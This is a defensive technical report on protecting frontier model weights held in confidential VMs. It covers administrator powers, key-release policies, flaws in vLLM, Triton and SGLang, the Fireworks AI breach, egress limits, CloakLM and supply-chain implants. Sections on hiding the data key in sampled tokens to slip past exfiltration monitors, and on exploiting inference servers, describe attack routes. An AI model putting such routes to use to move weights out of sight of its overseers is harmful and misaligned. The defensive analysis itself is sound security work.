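Fixes can take a long time to arrive through normal updates. In late November 2026, more than 16 months after AMD released the StackWarp fix, the Linux distribution Debian's page tracking it, *CVE-2025-29943*, still listed the microcode packages for two released versions as vulnerable. A Debian server may have received the fix through its BIOS instead, so this doesn't show that any particular machine is exposed.

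A minimum version also can't protect against a flaw that has no fix yet. Researchers told AMD about StackWarp on 24 March 2025, and AMD released a microcode fix 112 days later. During that time, anyone who had found the flaw independently could have used it against a server that passed every check. After a fix, an owner who raises the minimum has to restart or shut down servers still running the older version, because they already have the key.

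The owner can limit how much a successful attack yields by encrypting each half of the one-terabyte file with a different key and giving each server only the key it needs. If one data key encrypts the whole file, a thief who breaks into either of the two confidential VMs can decrypt all of it. Separate keys would limit the immediate loss to half the model, although RAND thought that even a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous.

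The serving image can also wipe the data key from memory once the GPUs have loaded the weights. This would stop a thief who gets in later and looks only for the key. But a thief with full control of the VM could still make the GPUs send the weights back.

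## What can a cloud administrator still do?

An intruder in the hypervisor needs a flaw in the isolation to get past a confidential VM. A cloud administrator already has legitimate powers over the servers and may be able to misuse those instead. The administrator might be dishonest, acting under a threat or a government order, or an intruder with a stolen login. The owner of the weights needs the same defences in all three cases, because the commands and permissions are the same.

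Confidential computing stops a cloud administrator from stealing the weights directly by reading memory or copying disks. A thief would then target the accounts that approve serving images, configure the key service and grant people access to either. Some may belong to the cloud company, but others belong to the owner of the weights or to a firm that serves the model for the owner.

### The administrator's powers

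| Power | Use to a thief on an ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Console access | Log in to the VM or read its messages | Harmless if the image allows no login and prints no secrets |
| Memory dump | Copy the weights | Harmless |
| Disk snapshot | Copy the files | Harmless for encrypted files, but the administrator can restore an old disk |
| Live migration | Move the running VM to a server the thief controls | Harmless if the VM forbids it or checks the destination |
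| Firmware update | Install a flawed or malicious version | Old versions remain a risk unless the key-release policy rejects them |
| Remote management controller | Control the server from beneath its operating system | No access to protected memory, but control of power and settings |
| Storage and network changes | Copy or redirect the weights | Yields encrypted data, but the administrator can lift limits on outgoing traffic |
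| Launching and stopping machines | Start a copy of the server, or shut it down | Copies stay inside a TEE, but shutdown remains possible |

The memory dump is harmless as long as the isolation has no unpatched flaw, but several of the administrator's other powers are harmless only if the owner has prepared for them.

A cloud console shows an administrator the VM's text screen, even when the VM's network is down. Memory encryption doesn't hide this text because the VM sends it out. The administrator can try passwords if the serving image offers a login prompt there, and can read the data key if an error message includes it.

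A cloud administrator can undo a security decision by restoring an old disk. Suppose the model owner runs a key service in a TEE and keeps its policy on an encrypted disk. The owner withdraws a flawed serving image on Monday, and the administrator then restores Sunday's snapshot. The old disk is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the flawed image qualifies for the key again. Because encryption doesn't prove that data is up to date, the key service also needs a version counter stored where the administrator can't roll it back.

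Live migration moves a running VM to another server, usually so that staff can repair the first one. An ordinary hypervisor does this by copying the VM's memory. A confidential VM's memory must stay encrypted during the move, and trusted software has to check the destination before it passes on the keys. Intel and AMD attestations both show whether a VM allows migration, so the key service can refuse any VM that does. Owners of large models should lose little by this, because VMs with whole GPUs attached usually can't migrate while running.

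A remote management controller is a small separate computer on the server's circuit board. Administrators use it to restart the server, view its screen or install firmware when the main system is off. It is outside the TEE, so it shouldn't be able to read the weights. But it gives an administrator another way to reinstall old firmware or change a risky setting.

The administrator also controls the cloud's network rules, which an owner might use to stop the serving machines from sending large amounts of data to unknown addresses. Removing that limit alone gains the administrator nothing, because the TEE still holds the weights, but it could help an accomplice who has taken over the inference server.

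Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that operators who can't log in to customers' machines usually still have a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring services. In the one-terabyte example, an administrator could start two extra confidential VMs from the approved image. If the key-release policy checks only the hardware and the image, both will receive the key. The administrator still can't read the weights, but can now attack private copies of the service, where there are no customers to notice anything odd. The owner can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any key release beyond the expected number.

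The operator can also deny service at any time. An outage doesn't reveal the weights, but it can put the owner under pressure. If attestation keeps failing and customers complain, an engineer may loosen the key-release policy to restore service. Spare capacity with another cloud company would reduce this pressure but would add another set of administrators.

### A provider's promise or a hardware barrier

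A cloud company can also keep its staff out through how it designs its systems. Amazon's Nitro System, launched in 2017, combines a deliberately small hypervisor with special cards that handle storage, networking and control of the server. AWS says nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. Staff who maintain the servers can only use a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

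Because of this restriction, AWS engineers can't investigate a rare fault on the affected server and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. AWS also includes the no-access guarantee in its service terms, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, so customers have a contractual commitment as well as a technical description.

In late 2022 AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review seven claims about Nitro, including that staff cannot log in to a host and that AWS logs all use of the administrative commands. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori quotes NCC's conclusion that it "found no gaps" in the design that would compromise those claims.

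The review is much narrower than that headline suggests. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) explains that NCC relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS documents, and did no practical testing. NCC did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or physical security. It could not confirm that AWS had built the system as described. It also gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was forced to.

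NCC did find sensible limits on individual administrators. Each command needs a token that expires quickly, and quotas restrict how many systems one person can affect. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. NCC also argued that AWS staff have no reason to want customers' data and that such access would hurt AWS's business. This argument is reasonable for most customers, but less so for model weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, because an employee could find a buyer for them.

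NCC left out the hypervisor, but AWS has since produced better evidence about it. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to the memory of customers' VMs. AWS proved mathematically that this component keeps one VM's private data from everyone else. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a VM, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. So far the component runs on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, whereas H100 servers normally have Intel or AMD processors.

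A proof about one piece of software doesn't prevent AWS from installing another. AWS designs the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor, approves the updates and operates the servers. If a government ordered AWS to give it access, or a group of senior staff conspired, the customer would be relying on AWS's own safeguards.

With Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the cloud company can't sign new processor firmware, and a thief would need help from the chip manufacturer or a flaw in its product. The owner of the weights also gets a fresh attestation each time a server requests the key, instead of relying on a review from 2023. This protects the weights better against a coerced cloud company, but the advantage is less clear against a single dishonest technician. Researchers keep finding flaws in the processors' isolation, and a technician with full control of an ordinary hypervisor could exploit them.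 Ideally, an owner would have both a hardware barrier and an operator whose staff can't log in to the host.

### Who should hold which powers

The owner must also decide how to divide powers among the people involved. NVIDIA's design for private models on customers' machines lists seven parties and specifies what each should control. Five of them matter most for protecting the weights.

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
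|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | Customers' infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Platform operator | Keep the machines running and launch them correctly | Readable weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Confidential computing software supplier | Provide correct attestation and measurement tools, and patch them | Production model keys, unless it runs the key service |
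| Key-release authority | Enforce the policy and keep an audit record | Control of hosts or VMs, by default |
| Application developer | Control users' access and handle their data properly | Model keys and readable weights |

One company can fill several of these roles. The owner in the one-terabyte example might rent servers from a cloud company, start from its ready-made VM image and use its key service. The cloud company would then be the platform operator, the software supplier and the key-release authority. An administrator with enough authority there might be able to bypass all three sets of controls.

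The powers to separate are control of the host, the serving image and the key-release policy. Someone with two of them can often steal the weights without defeating the TEE:

- **Image and policy.** The thief builds an image that uploads the decrypted weights, approves it, and runs it on any suitable rented server.
- **Host and policy.** The thief changes the policy to allow debugging, starts the approved image in debug mode and reads its memory.
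- **Host and image.** The thief still needs someone else to approve the altered image. That person may do so without looking if the usual team built it.

Control of the policy is the most dangerous of the three because it can be enough by itself to steal the weights, as in the earlier AWS example. If two people have to approve policy changes, neither should be able to build images alone.

One administrator may also be able to reset both approvers' passwords. Redford and Kuan observe that in some organisations a few administrators have full access to many systems, often including those that control access to everything else. A thief who takes over one of their accounts could pose as both approvers. Even hardware signing keys wouldn't help if the administrator could register replacements.

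A TEE protects the weights from the model developer's own administrators only if they can't approve images or edit the key-release policy. An administrator who can do either can get the weights, however well the hardware keeps out the cloud company.

The AI company Cohere has tried to exclude its own staff from a commercial service, though to protect customers' prompts rather than weights. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both Cohere and the cloud provider as parties that customers don't have to trust. But the trusted components include the build pipeline, which produces the VM image and registers its measurements. Whoever controls that pipeline has considerable power over what runs in the TEE. To address this, Cohere makes the builds open and reproducible, so that an outsider can rebuild the image and check that the measurements match. The owner of a private model could do something similar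 by having a separate team rebuild each image before approving it.

Emergency access is harder to arrange. Many companies keep a powerful account for use when normal logins fail. If that account can edit the key-release policy, it is as valuable to a thief as the key itself, but without it the company could lock itself out of its own model. Splitting the emergency credential among several people would be a reasonable compromise.

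### The Fireworks AI breach

In October 2026 intruders got into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, in two separate incidents. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached settings for model evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored access keys. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models.

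The other incident began at a third-party cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Intruders attacked the provider on 23 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the next day they used the provider to reach the development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, in a report carried by Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

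Fireworks disclosed on 9 November that the intruders had also reached weights. For a limited set of accounts, the affected data included secrets, datasets and "incomplete" models. Claims Journal links this exposure to the stolen credentials in early October, so it is unclear whether the intruders also got weights through the cloud provider. "Incomplete" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a late training checkpoint, which could be valuable, or a file missing most of its layers, which might be useless.

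The weights may not have been the main target. Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, and selling access requires working logins, not a copy of the model.

A TEE around production serving would probably have made little difference. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the thefts involved internal credentials, evaluation jobs and development machines, and that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service. Encrypting the incomplete weights and releasing the key only to attested software might have helped, as long as the stolen credentials couldn't change the key-release policy. Fireworks has not explained how the intruders first obtained those credentials.

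A strict key-release policy should make running an unauthorised workload useless, since an unapproved program can't get the key. Such a policy is practical for a serving image that changes every few weeks. But developers may change their programs many times a day, and if every change needs two approvals, they will want a looser policy or a readable copy of the weights. As part of its response, Fireworks moved some training jobs into an environment with extra network and storage protection. That makes the machines harder to reach, but an administrator who can still start programs there may be able to read whatever the developers can.

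## What happens when the inference server itself is exploited?

A flaw in how the inference server handles customers' requests may let a thief run commands on the server by sending it a request, without a stolen login. Security engineers call this remote code execution.

Confidential computing leaves this route open. The inference server runs inside the TEE and needs the weights in usable form, so an intruder who controls it has the same access. In the one-terabyte example, the intruder could make the eight GPUs in a server send their 500 gigabytes of weights back to the confidential VM. The other server runs the same image, so the same attack would probably work there too.

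### What attestation misses

The measurements in an attestation describe the software that the VM started with. An exploit changes the program in memory later and leaves those measurements as they were. An owner who asked for a fresh attestation every hour would keep receiving valid signatures and approved measurements, even from a server that an intruder had controlled for a week. (Malicious code that was in the image before launch raises different problems, because the measurements do cover it.)

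An intruder inside the VM can also request the data key again, using their own temporary key pair. The request passes every check because it comes from the approved image on genuine hardware. Wiping the data key from memory after loading the weights therefore helps only if the key service also rejects requests outside a planned restart.

The attack can come from the host as well as from a customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the image also contains programs that contact the key service, look up internet addresses and open encrypted connections. The host carries the replies, so a thief who controls the host could try to exploit those programs by sending malformed replies. The thief can also reach any network port the VM leaves open. A company might normally leave an internal interface without a password because only its own machines can reach it. With a confidential VM, the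 untrusted host can reach it too, so the image needs its own firewall and login checks.

### Recent flaws in inference software

Researchers found serious flaws in three widely used inference servers in 2025 and 2026: vLLM, NVIDIA's Triton and SGLang.

The vLLM attack began with an invalid image. Operating systems place programs at random memory addresses so that attackers don't know where to find them. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that vLLM revealed one of these addresses in its error message for the image. This cut the possible locations from 4 billion to about eight.

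The attacker then sent a link to a malicious video. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, the software that vLLM used to decode video did not check whether one part of a picture would fit in the memory set aside for it. The excess data could overwrite an address that the program later jumped to, which let the attacker run any command and take over the server. Version 0.14.1 removed memory addresses from error messages and updated the video software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that a default vLLM installation requires no login, and that the attack was still possible with API keys (passwords that programs send with their requests) turned on.

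The attack on Triton described in Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* also began with a revealing error message. Two of Triton's internal programs exchange data through an area of shared memory with a secret name, and an oversized request made Triton return an error containing that name. Triton also lets customers use shared memory for their own data, but it did not check whether the area a customer named was one of Triton's internal ones. An attacker could therefore read and change Triton's internal data through ordinary requests, and from there take control of the server. Wiz withheld the details of that last step. NVIDIA released a fix, version 25.07, in August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the problem.

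One SGLang flaw lets an attacker steal the weights without running commands. SGLang can broadcast a model's weights to other machines. In July 2026 CERT/CC reported that if the operator had set no API keys, a remote attacker could use two of SGLang's interfaces to start such a broadcast and receive all the weights. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) records that a proof-of-concept exploit exists. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected.

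When CERT/CC published its notice, it had been unable to coordinate a fix with SGLang's maintainers and knew of no patch. It advised operators to restrict access to the server and turn off interfaces they don't use. Setting API keys should prevent the unauthorised broadcast, but another of the six flaws in the notice could reveal API keys when the operator had set only an administrator's key.

Triton and SGLang have had other flaws that could let an attacker run code. The table draws on three CERT/CC notices, as well as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026).

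| Software and date | Entry point | What was vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, May 2026 | A way around the login check | Versions before 26.03 | Lutra Security |
| SGLang, May 2026 | A packaged Python object in a request | Servers with custom output processing turned on | CERT/CC |
| SGLang, July 2026 | An unprotected network port | Servers using a backup feature for mixture-of-experts models | CERT/CC |
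| SGLang, July 2026 | A malicious add-on for fine-tuning | No patch at publication | CERT/CC |
| SGLang, October 2026 | Code hidden in a filter setting | Versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | OffSeq |

Switching to another inference server may not help much, because the projects share code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced flaws in vLLM, SGLang, and servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others to the same mistake. The servers accepted network messages in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Developers had copied the unsafe code between projects, sometimes line for line.

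Most of these disclosures concern control of the server. Wiz names model theft as a possible result and OX Security mentions data theft, but neither describes copying a model's weights. Copying them should be easy after a takeover, since the compromised program has to be able to read them. The SGLang broadcast flaw is the clearest evidence that a request alone can be enough.

Triton also keeps needing fixes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) lists further vulnerabilities in September, affecting versions up to 26.06. For each fix, the owner has to build, measure and approve a new serving image, then withdraw the old one so that a thief can't relaunch it.

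### How a TEE helps and hinders defenders

A TEE makes a break-in harder to notice. Security tools on an ordinary host may be able to inspect a VM's memory or watch what its programs do, but a TEE blocks this access. The host can still see how much data leaves the VM and how busy its processors are.

The owner can put a monitoring program inside the image instead. It could record much more activity, but it would also add code for an attacker to exploit, and its reports would need a way out of the TEE. An intruder who gained full control of the VM could turn the monitor off or make it report that nothing was wrong.

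Confidential computing encourages owners to keep the image small, since they have to review and measure everything in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the server needs. The vLLM flaw shows why. A text-only service doesn't need a video decoder, and an image without one would not have had the fatal bug. OX Security similarly advised operators who couldn't update at once to consider turning off video.

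Inference servers are hard to shrink much further because they depend on large packages such as PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. An owner who needs video could decode it in a separate VM that never receives the weights or the data key. To reach the model, an intruder who exploited the decoder would still have to break into the inference server through the narrow connection between the two.

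A fixed image also limits how long an intruder can stay. Restarting the VM from the approved image removes any changes they made in memory. But they can send the same malicious request again and resume an interrupted download.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

An intruder who can read the weights still has to send them somewhere. Model weights are unusually large for a secret, so a limit on outgoing traffic can make the theft very slow. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second:

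8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Sending one terabyte of weights at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days. A thief may need to send less, by rounding the weights to four bits or by taking only the tenth of the model that RAND advised defenders to treat as worth stealing.

| Outgoing limit | Whole file, 1 TB | Four-bit version, 500 GB | A tenth, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
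| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9.3 days |
| 80 kilobits per second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 116 days |

The last row is roughly the rate needed to answer customers in the one-terabyte example. At 2,500 tokens per second and about four bytes of text per token, the answers come to 10 kilobytes, or 80 kilobits, per second. The real limit would have to be higher to allow for busy periods and the formatting around each answer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends setting the limit at the minimum that legitimate customers need, and mentions compressing the answers to lower it further.

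Services that produce images or video need far more outgoing capacity than text services. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests physically separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that assemble the final output. The servers with the weights could then have an outgoing data limit suited to text, while other machines handle the large files.

A single limit on a whole fleet is much weaker than a separate limit on each server. If a company ran 1,000 copies of the example service, their normal answers would add up to 80 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the model in about 28 hours, but customers would notice because every answer would stop. A thief who used only a tenth would finish in under 12 days and might not cause an obvious fault.

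*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025 along with its Claude Opus 4 model. A report by Anthropic lists "egress bandwidth controls" among its new measures to protect weights against thieves other than governments. The website AI for Less Suffering reproduces a passage in which the company expects to lower the limits until copying the weights undetected is very difficult, even for an attacker who has "otherwise significantly compromised our systems". The wording implies that the limits were not yet that low.

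### Who enforces the limit

A limit inside the serving image is a weak defence, because an intruder who gains full control of the VM can remove it. The limit needs to be somewhere the inference server can't change, such as a network device or the program on the host that carries the VM's traffic.

The same device or program can apply an allow-list, which restricts the addresses the VM may contact. The example's servers need to reach the key service, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, each other and the gateway that passes answers to customers. An allow-list would stop an intruder from uploading the weights to a rented server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list may be too broad, or that nobody may update it when the image changes. An entry for a large public storage service, for example, could let a thief upload the weights to their own account there.

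Whoever runs the host or network can lift restrictions on the inference server's outgoing traffic. NVIDIA's design for private models on customers' machines gives the customer control of outgoing traffic and the platform operator control of the network. This protects the customer's data, but the model's owner has to rely on other companies to limit the theft of its weights. A dishonest customer could take control of the inference server with a malicious request, then remove the restrictions on outgoing traffic.

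Running the gateway in its own TEE would not solve this, because a compromised inference server could send the weights straight to the host, which could pass them on without using the gateway. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore work best against an outsider who has broken into the server but has no help from the people who run it.

### Hiding weights in answers

The limit on outbound data can't be zero, because the service has to send answers. A thief can pose as a customer and have the compromised server put pieces of the weights in its replies. An allow-list of destinations would not stop this, because the replies go to the usual gateway.

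*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message to leave only if it matches an incoming request. This stops the server from starting an upload by itself and forces the thief to keep sending requests that the company can count and trace to an account. The paper also recommends checking customers' identities and monitoring the traffic.

An intruder can hide stolen data in sensible text, since a reply full of scrambled data would be easy to spot. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token and uses random numbers to choose among them. The intruder could replace these random choices with ones that encode the weights. To detect this, another machine can rerun the same prompts with the same random numbers and check that it gets nearly the same answers. That machine also needs the weights, so the owner must protect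 it as well.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a way to run this check after every response without false alarms accumulating. On four models, the method quickly caught attackers who did not know the random numbers. Attackers who knew them were harder to catch, and some who sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 responses.

That rate is far too slow for the weights themselves. At 0.03 bits per token and 2,500 tokens per second, sending the one-terabyte file would take about 3,400 years. The data key is only 256 bits long, however:

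256 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 8,500 tokens

This is about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who has already copied the encrypted file from storage needs nothing else, so the size of the weights doesn't protect the owner here.

### Scrambling weights in GPU memory

CloakLM (Jain et al., June 2026) is designed to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks. Someone who copies the raw memory can use that order to find where each layer begins and ends, then rebuild the model.

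CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order and scatters their contents around the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It can reshuffle the pieces while the model runs. The inference server still reads the weights in the right order, because the GPU records where each piece is. CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

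Jain and colleagues assume the attacker is outside the serving software. The attacker might control another machine or GPU in the same data centre, or have physical access to the server. In tests, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of its contents until the model gave a known correct answer. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. CloakLM's dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

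The evidence on tapping the connection is weaker. Jain and colleagues recorded transfers in software and simulated what a hardware tap would capture. They targeted a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. The rebuilt copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

CloakLM adds little overhead. It did not measurably slow the models' answers when it reshuffled the memory once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps, though each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Loading a 30-billion-weight model took 35.5 seconds longer with CloakLM.

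None of this protects against an exploited inference server, which can request the weights in the right order. Jain and colleagues also exclude a compromised hypervisor or operating system from their threat model. They describe their goal as making theft harder, but how much harder may depend on the thief's method. Each 2-megabyte piece still contains readable weights, so a thief might be able to sort the pieces by their contents instead of trying different orders, especially if the model was fine-tuned from a public one.

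CloakLM could still be useful alongside confidential computing. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks access to GPU memory but does not encrypt it, so CloakLM's scrambling would add an obstacle for an attacker who got past the access controls.

### Imitating the model instead

An attacker can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the original model's answers, without exploiting the server. The new model has different weights but behaves similarly. It may be worse at anything the attacker did not ask about, and the attacker has to pay for the training, unlike someone who copies the weights.

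Isolation doesn't prevent imitation, because the answers are supposed to leave the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a confidential model needs defences against attempts to extract it from the running service, but memory encryption and attestation don't provide them. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help much. A billion tokens of answers come to about 4 gigabytes of text, 1/250 the size of the weights in the example, and an attacker can collect them through many accounts over several months. Identity checks and limits on each customer's use are more relevant.

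A break-in could make it easier to train a new model to imitate the original. Customers normally see only the tokens in the model's answer, but an intruder in the inference server could also record the probabilities of the alternatives. The new model could then learn much more from each answer. If a strict traffic limit would make copying the weights take years, the intruder might do better to collect these probabilities instead.

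## Does attestation catch a supply-chain implant?

A thief who can't find a flaw in the serving software could try to plant one. In a supply-chain attack, someone adds malicious code or circuitry to a product before the customer receives it, and the customer installs it without knowing. The product could be a free software library, a GPU driver or the server itself.

Attestation shows that software matches a measurement someone has approved, but not that the software is harmless. It therefore catches an implant added after approval but misses one added before.

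### Before and after approval

Suppose the owner of the one-terabyte model builds a serving image and adds its measurements to the key-release policy. A thief then breaks into the store that holds the image and adds a few lines of code to one library to upload the weights once the image has decrypted them. When a server starts the altered image, its measurements no longer match the policy, so the key service doesn't release the key. The thief causes an outage but can't read the weights, so attestation closes this route.

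If the thief got the same lines into the library a week earlier, Monday's build would include them, and the measurements the owner approves would already cover the implant. The key service would apply its policy correctly and send the key to a server running the thief's code. Restarting the server would remove an intruder who had broken in with a malicious request, but the implant would start again with it.

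Limits on outgoing traffic slow an implant just as they slow an intruder, but in both cases they help less if an accomplice already has the encrypted file.

An implant usually can't hide by falsifying its own measurement. As a VM starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and adds the result to a running total in a protected register:

new total = H(old total ‖ H(next component))

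Software can add hashes to the total but can't reset it or choose its value, so an implant can't remove its own hash, which was added before it ran. The exception is an implant in the first component to run, because nothing measures that component and it could record false hashes for everything after it. In a confidential VM, the processor and its firmware take the first measurement, so such an implant would have to be in one of them.

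### Who measures what

| Part | Does the attestation cover it? | Who measures it | Who sets the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source libraries | Yes, as part of the serving image | The processor, then software in the VM | The model's owner |
| Compilers and build machines | No, only the files they produce | Nobody | Nobody |
| Serving image | Yes | The processor, then software in the VM | The model's owner |
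| GPU driver | Yes, as part of the serving image | The processor, then software in the VM | The owner, using NVIDIA's files |
| GPU firmware | Yes | The GPU | NVIDIA |
| Processor firmware | Yes | The processor | Intel or AMD |
| Management controllers and network processors | Not normally | The device, if it supports attestation | The device's manufacturer |
| The circuits in a chip | No | Nobody | Nobody |

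The owner can inspect most of what the first three rows list. Further down the table, the owner increasingly has to rely on a manufacturer for the correct value.

### Open-source libraries

Inference servers depend on many free packages, and attackers have compromised one that AI companies use widely. In March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM lets a program use many different language models through one interface, and companies often run it as a gateway in front of their inference servers. The added code searched the machine for cloud logins, SSH keys and Kubernetes secrets, and sent them to the attackers. In one version, the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

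The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its build process, and apparently got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through it.

The malware looked for logins, not model weights. If an owner had built a serving image with one of the bad versions, attestation would have measured the image and the key service would have accepted it. But a well-designed serving image has few logins to steal, so the malware would probably do more harm on a gateway or a developer's computer outside the TEE, where it might find an account that can edit the key-release policy.

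PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours, so a company that waits a week before using any new release would have avoided them. So would a company that pins its packages, meaning that its build accepts only files whose hashes it recorded in advance. But when a new release fixes a serious flaw in an inference server, waiting gives attackers an extra week to exploit it. A sensible compromise might be to wait by default and review urgent fixes by hand.

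### Compilers and build machines

An attestation identifies a finished image but not how it was built. A thief who controls the build machine could produce a malicious image from clean source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the build environment as a separate component of a confidential system.

The best-known attack of this kind hit SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, in 2020. Malware on its build machine waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a malicious version, and put the original back afterwards, so developers who looked at the source saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

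A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, can do the same thing in a way that is harder to detect. In 1984, Ken Thompson described how a malicious compiler could add a back door to a login program. The compiler could also recognise its own source code and add the malicious code to every new version of itself, so the back door would not appear in the source of either program.

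Encrypting the weights for an attested image therefore shifts the attack to the build process. A thief who controls the build machine doesn't have to defeat the TEE, because the owner will approve the thief's image and send it the key.

An owner can also run the build inside a TEE and have the TEE sign a statement that links the source code to the finished image. This protects the build from other software on the same machine. It doesn't help if the compiler was already malicious when the owner approved the compiler.

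### The serving image

A serving image may be tens of gigabytes, too large to load into memory and hash before every start. A common solution is a hash tree. The owner divides the disk into blocks of 4,096 bytes, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes until only one is left. For a 20 GB image with 32-byte hashes, the numbers are:

4,882,813 blocks → 38,147 → 299 → 3 → 1

The attestation covers only the top hash. Whenever the VM reads a block from the disk, it recalculates the hashes from that block up to the top one and refuses the block if they don't match. The VM therefore won't use a block in which someone has changed even a single byte.

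Attestation measures only what is in the image. If a start-up script downloads a package or a settings file from the internet, the measurement covers the script but not the download. A thief could tamper with the download after the owner has approved the image. The script needs to check anything it fetches against a hash stored in the script, or preferably fetch nothing except the encrypted weights.

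A smaller image also gives a thief fewer places to hide code. The operating system in an NVIDIA reference design omits the usual Linux distribution and keeps only the files the workload needs, which still include the large machine learning libraries.

### Checking the image before approving it

Reproducible builds, which Cohere uses, are one defence against a compromised build machine. Ordinary builds of the same source code can produce different files because, for example, tools insert the current time or list files in the order the disk returns them. Once developers have removed these differences, a second team building from the same source should get an image with the same hash, unless one of the build machines has added something.

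This would have exposed the change at SolarWinds. It would also have exposed the malicious code in LiteLLM, because that code was in the uploaded packages but not in the project's public source.

Independent rebuilding is only as good as the independence. If each of two build systems had a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, and the two had nothing in common, the chance of both would be:

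0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent

But two teams at the same company may well use the same compiler, package store and administrator accounts, and one break-in could then affect both. The teams need compilers with different origins to guard against a malicious one. Different compilers produce different files from the same source, so the teams can't just compare their images. Instead, each team can use its own compiler to build a third compiler from the same source. If nothing has been tampered with, the two copies of the third compiler will behave identically, and when each copy compiles that source again, the outputs should match exactly.

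Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code in the source. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package included in most Linux systems, had hidden a back door in it. The engineer found it only because remote logins had become about half a second slower. Part of the code was in the project's test files, and a script in the release archive activated it. Two teams that built from that archive would have got matching hashes and the same back door.

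Someone therefore has to read the code, which is why RAND asked for an audit of everything that runs in the TEE. An audit is realistic for a small program that passes the key along, but no single company is likely to manage one for PyTorch, which has millions of lines of code and changes daily. Companies that use the same libraries could share the work by each reviewing some of the changes and publishing the hashes of the versions they have checked. A shared review would still sometimes miss a back door as well hidden as the one in XZ Utils.

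NVIDIA releases much of its GPU software only as compiled binaries, without source code. An owner can check that these binaries are the ones NVIDIA released, but can't rebuild them. Even a perfectly reproducible serving image contains some of these binaries.

Some operators also publish every approved measurement in a public log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. This mainly helps against an insider who secretly approves a malicious image to steal the weights. If the key service releases keys only for measurements in the log, the insider has to publish the image's hash, and colleagues may ask where it came from. The log reveals nothing about the software's contents, so companies with private code can use one too. The log won't expose an implant in an image that everyone believes is genuine, because that image's entry looks like any other.

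### Drivers and GPU firmware

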